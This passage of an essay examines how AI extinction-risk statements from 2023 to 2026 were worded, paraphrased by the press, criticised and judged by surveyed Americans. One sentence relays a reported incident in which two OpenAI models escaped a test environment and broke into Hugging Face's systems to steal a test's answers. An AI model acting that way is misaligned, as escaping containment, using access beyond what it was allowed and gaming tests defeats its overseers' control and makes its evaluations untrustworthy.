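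Omitting details is a milder strategy than using a vague word. The signatories could all mean the same thing by "extinction" while leaving out their probabilities, dates and favored measures. Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign honestly. But readers had to guess what the statement omitted, and hostile readers could guess uncharitably.

The Center for AI Safety published a preamble to the statement, which mentioned "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" and explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* observed that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks also called for action on "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment".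 That list is also confusing, because many specialists consider permanent disempowerment an existential outcome, not an immediate one.

### From "alongside" to "on par with"

Most of the headlines kept the word "extinction", unlike some of the headlines about surveys of AI researchers, but they changed the comparison. The statement had listed AI alongside nuclear war, and the Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* presented the two risks as equal. Roose's opening sentence did the same, describing AI as a societal risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". Zahn (2023) completed the headline *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* with "like pandemics and nuclear war", then wrote of "mass extinction", a term that usually refers to the loss of many species.

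Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, stayed closer to the original by applying the comparison to the priority rather than the danger. The headlines from DW and the Los Angeles Times (*Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology*, 2023) left out the comparison.

Journalists are only partly to blame for "on par". The Center for AI Safety headlined its own press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". As with the headings in AI Impacts' survey reports, the same people wrote both the careful version and the stronger one.

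### What critics of the statement answered

On the day the statement appeared, the philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), that combined all three kinds of objection. They called "risks from AI" an ambiguous phrase that implies an autonomous rogue agent. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same damage much earlier and was therefore the more likely danger.

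An unclear phrase probably did create some false disagreement here. The Center for AI Safety also worries about people misusing AI, and its list of eight kinds of risk includes AI-designed chemical weapons, as the Los Angeles Times reported. If the sentence had read "extinction caused by AI systems or by people using them", Lazar and colleagues would have had to drop that objection.

Lazar and colleagues would have kept the others. They thought a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and doubted that extinction from AI was urgent. They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centers at once. Since the signatories weren't doing so, Lazar and colleagues inferred that most of them expected runaway AI only after some unpredictable scientific advance. The inference was reasonable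 because the statement gave no date, but it is still a guess. A company head might expect dangerous AI soon and keep building because competitors would otherwise build it first.

Lazar and colleagues also distrusted the industry leaders who signed, comparing them to people who want to profit from bringing fire and also be trusted as the firefighters. They expected the regulations these leaders proposed to increase the leaders' own power, an objection that would apply even if the forecast were correct.

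*Nature*'s editors responded in June 2023 with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called for "serious discussion about actual risks". "Actual" could mean harms that are already happening, in which case the editors were arguing about which risks deserve attention and left open how likely extinction is. It could also mean risks that really exist, in which case they were denying that extinction is one of them.

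Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, took the editorial as a dismissal of the risk. Both have held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They offered commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of AI that threatens the species. They wrote that nobody had shown the risk was anywhere near that low, and that *Nature*'s editors lacked the expertise to show it.

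That is a strong reply to the claim that extinction won't happen, but a weaker one to the claim that present harms deserve more attention, although Price and Connelly also argued that people can worry about both. The exchange began with a complaint about how others talk about risk, and the word "actual" makes it hard to tell how much the two sides disagreed.

Gebru's reply focused on motives. According to Swoboda and colleagues, she described talk of existential risk at a June 2023 conference as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies, and questioned the credibility of those who switch from praising AI to warning about it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the statement's signatories also included academics, politicians and members of civil society groups, many of whom don't share the executives' interests. That answers the charge that the statement was merely an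 industry campaign, but it doesn't show that the executives were sincere.

Other critics rejected the forecast without speculating about motives, and they are the clearest examples of people who understood it and disagreed. In a letter headed *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that he really respected some of the scientists who had signed, but he asked for a conversation about "realistic risks". Fortune (2023) reported that in July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, organized a letter whose signatories strongly disagreed with the doomsday predictions of Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Altman had described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us", so there was little doubt about what he meant.

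### How Americans answered

On June 2 and 3, within days of the statement's release, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 American adults about it and weighted the results to match the population. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. On a question about support instead of agreement, 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it.

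The same people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 15% and the mean 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people gave exactly zero. Even if everyone who answered zero also disagreed with the statement, the share who disagreed but thought extinction possible must be at least

26% − 13% = 13%

So at least half of those who disagreed did not rule out extinction. Some may have put its probability at a fraction of a percent, but they must have had a different or additional reason for rejecting the sentence.

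Agreement with the statement is also easy to misinterpret. About 68% of Americans worried about AI's negative effects at most "a little bit" in their daily lives. Elsey and Moss warn that people who endorse the statement may not support policies that treat AI like pandemics or nuclear weapons, and that people who reject it may still support some measures against AI risk.

To find out why people disagreed, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to rate the same sentence and explain their answers in their own words. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) analyzes the explanations from the 342 people who disagreed, about 31% of the sample. The results are unweighted, so the 31% doesn't show that disagreement had risen since the first survey.

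One researcher sorted the comments into themes, and a second reviewed and recoded them. A comment could belong to several themes. The coders counted only what people had explicitly written. "AI is nothing to worry about", for example, would not count as a denial that AI could cause extinction.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
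| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |
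| AI has no body | 0.6% | "how it could possibly achieve it without a physical body" |

The 23.4% is a share only of the people who disagreed, and amounts to about 80 people, or 7% of the full sample. It is a minimum because the coding was strict, and others may have doubted that AI could cause extinction without writing so, including some who agreed with the statement. Several of the 80 were concerned about other dangers from AI. One thought people were in much more danger from governments that use AI against their own citizens, and another wanted careful monitoring to prevent "bad effects".

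About half of those who disagreed wrote that other problems matter more, that AI isn't a threat yet, or both. Allowing for the 7.9% who gave both reasons, the total is

36% + 21.6% − 7.9% ≈ 50%

Objections about the timing and priority of the risk were more common than claims that extinction won't happen. Younger respondents were more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43.3% against 27.8%). Moss and Sleegers found this age difference while exploring the data and recommend checking it in a larger sample. Many comments named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention.

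### Did people misread the statement?

At least one respondent almost certainly misread the statement. They somewhat disagreed with it because, if AI is regulated, "it does not need to be extinct", apparently taking the statement to mean that AI should die out. The statement never specifies whose extinction it means, but few readers can have made this mistake.

The word "alongside" could have misled many more. Moss and Sleegers suggest three interpretations: AI is just as important as pandemics and nuclear war, AI belongs to roughly the same class of risk, or AI should be somewhere on the list. In many of the comments about other priorities, people rejected the first interpretation. One person wrote, "Not sure the risks are all equivalent." Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous than nuclear war could still agree that it belongs on the list.

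We can work out how much difference this could have made. The comments about other priorities came from about 123 people. Suppose all of them took "alongside" to mean "as important as" and would have accepted a milder version. Disagreement would have fallen from 31% of the sample to

(342 − 123) / 1,101 ≈ 20%

Even on this generous assumption, most of the disagreement would remain. The true effect is probably much smaller. Many of these people argued that other threats were more pressing, so they would probably have rejected a milder sentence too. The coders recorded people's objections but not their interpretations, so the data don't show how many misread the word.

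People who took the statement to mean that AI is as serious as nuclear war, and disagreed, may have understood the drafters correctly. The Center for AI Safety's own headline put the two risks "on scale" with each other.

People also don't always know why they hold an opinion, and Moss and Sleegers acknowledge that some of the reasons given in the comments may be explanations people made up afterwards. Someone who dislikes the whole subject may cite climate change because it is an easy reason to give.

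### A title that names the outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares named the outcome they feared in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. "Everyone dies" clearly means human extinction, not job losses or a permanent dictatorship.

The title is still a conditional claim, so there are two ways to disagree about the danger it describes. The chance that everyone dies from superintelligence is

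P(someone builds it) × P(everyone dies if someone builds it)

Someone who fully accepts the claim in the book's title but sees a 10% chance of superintelligence this century would put the chance of everyone dying this way at about 10%. Someone who thinks superintelligence is almost certain and has a 10% chance of killing everyone would report the same overall risk but would disagree with the book.

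At least some critics disputed the forecast itself. For example, the post *Against "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. That figure includes disempowerment, so the post's estimate for everyone dying can only be the same or lower. Clearer words would therefore leave the gap with Yudkowsky as wide as before, or widen it. The 2.6% would be compatible with the claim in the book's title only if the post's author considered it very unlikely that anyone will build superintelligence.

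Clear wording also cannot remove the worry in *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* that campaigners will count anyone who accepts the book's claim as a supporter of their policies. A blunt title may even increase that worry, because the claim that everyone will die can justify extreme measures.

### A list of harms with one demand

The Superintelligence Statement took the opposite approach. The Future of Life Institute, which had also organized the pause letter, published it in October 2025. Its preamble lists concerns from economic obsolescence to human extinction, but the statement calls specifically for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that lasts until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The institute has since counted over 134,000 signatures.

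People with very different fears could sign the statement. The Decoder reported that the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that superintelligence could destroy the "operating system of human civilization", while Prince Harry wanted AI to "serve humanity, not replace it". Neither remark mentions everyone dying. Citing the 134,000 signatures as evidence of how many people expect extinction would be a mistake, as it would be with the pause letter.

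This time, people paraphrased the demand in different ways. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety described the signatories as a coalition for a "moratorium". Zvi Mowshowitz used milder wording in the title of his post, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He placed the statement between the two texts of 2023, because it goes further than declaring a priority but doesn't ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI. The statement sets conditions but no date, whereas "prohibition" suggests a permanent ban and "for now" a brief one.

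The Decoder reported deep divisions in the field, with some critics making the familiar complaints that such warnings were exaggerated or strategic. People had made both complaints about the pause letter, which never mentioned extinction, and about the 2023 statement, which was almost entirely about it. If the wording had been the main cause of the complaints, they should have changed more when the wording changed. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same organizations and many of the same critics were involved each time, and people had already formed opinions about them.

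A later letter barely mentioned the feared outcome. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. It also reported that two OpenAI models had recently escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test.

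Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the letter attracted so many signatures partly because it didn't spell out the full scope of the existential threats. People could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. Hendrycks had given almost the same reason for keeping the 2023 statement short. That statement named the outcome, extinction, but no measures to prevent it. The employees asked for a measure without naming an outcome, so a government can act on their request without first deciding whether extinction is likely. Their letter is less useful to a reader who wants to know what they fear.

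### Replies with more than one possible cause

Much of the hostile press coverage in 2023 used words such as "hype" and "marketing", which combine a judgment about motives with a judgment about the facts. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* suggested in its headline that the May statement "might be more of the same hype". The *Los Angeles Times* columnist Brian Merchant had already argued that apocalyptic warnings serve a "marketing strategy" for someone in Altman's position. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes the journalist Natasha Lomas, who found it telling that executives were happy to join forces over existential risk but more reluctant to discuss the harms their tools were already causing.

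A person who calls a warning "hype" may have decided that the forecast is false and then looked for a motive behind it, or may have started out distrusting the companies and concluded that whatever they predict must be false. Either line of reasoning can produce the same article. The Columbia Journalism Review also described some observers who thought existential warnings were misplaced "or at least premature" and others who thought industry leaders were exaggerating the threat to look powerful and responsible. Some people surely held both views.

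The motives behind the statement are hard to establish, partly because a warning can be both sincere and profitable. Jacob Coxon claims that senior people at AI companies soften their language to sound sensible. This is some evidence against the theory that the statement was marketing, but he was writing three years later.

The Rethink Priorities comments suggest that the forecast and its urgency would have met resistance even without any suspicion of the industry. More than 300 people gave other reasons for rejecting the sentence, and distrust of the signatories isn't among the themes that Moss and Sleegers report. The evidence is limited, however, because the respondents apparently saw the sentence without the names beneath it, while newspaper readers usually saw Altman's name in the first few paragraphs.

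Objections about timing are also difficult to classify. Someone who writes that AI is "not yet" a threat may expect extinction in 200 years, may expect it never, or may think it could come in 20 years but that preparations can wait. People with the first two views disagree with many signatories about the forecast, while people with the third disagree about how long preparations take. Since the statement gave no date, some objectors may have thought they were contradicting signatories who privately agreed with them.

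A survey could separate these causes better than the published replies do. Researchers could randomly show people either the original sentence or a version that specifies the outcome, the period and a probability. Half of each group would see the names of company heads as signatories, and the other half would see only professors. Everyone would also estimate the chance of extinction. If fewer people agreed when they saw executives' names, but their estimates were the same, distrust would be the likely cause. If the specific version raised agreement among people with the same estimates, the original wording had probably confused them. People who understood the specific version, saw only professors' names and still disagreed would probably be rejecting the forecast or its importance. Moss, replying to a reader of his study, noted that an experiment on who delivers the message would be relatively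 straightforward.
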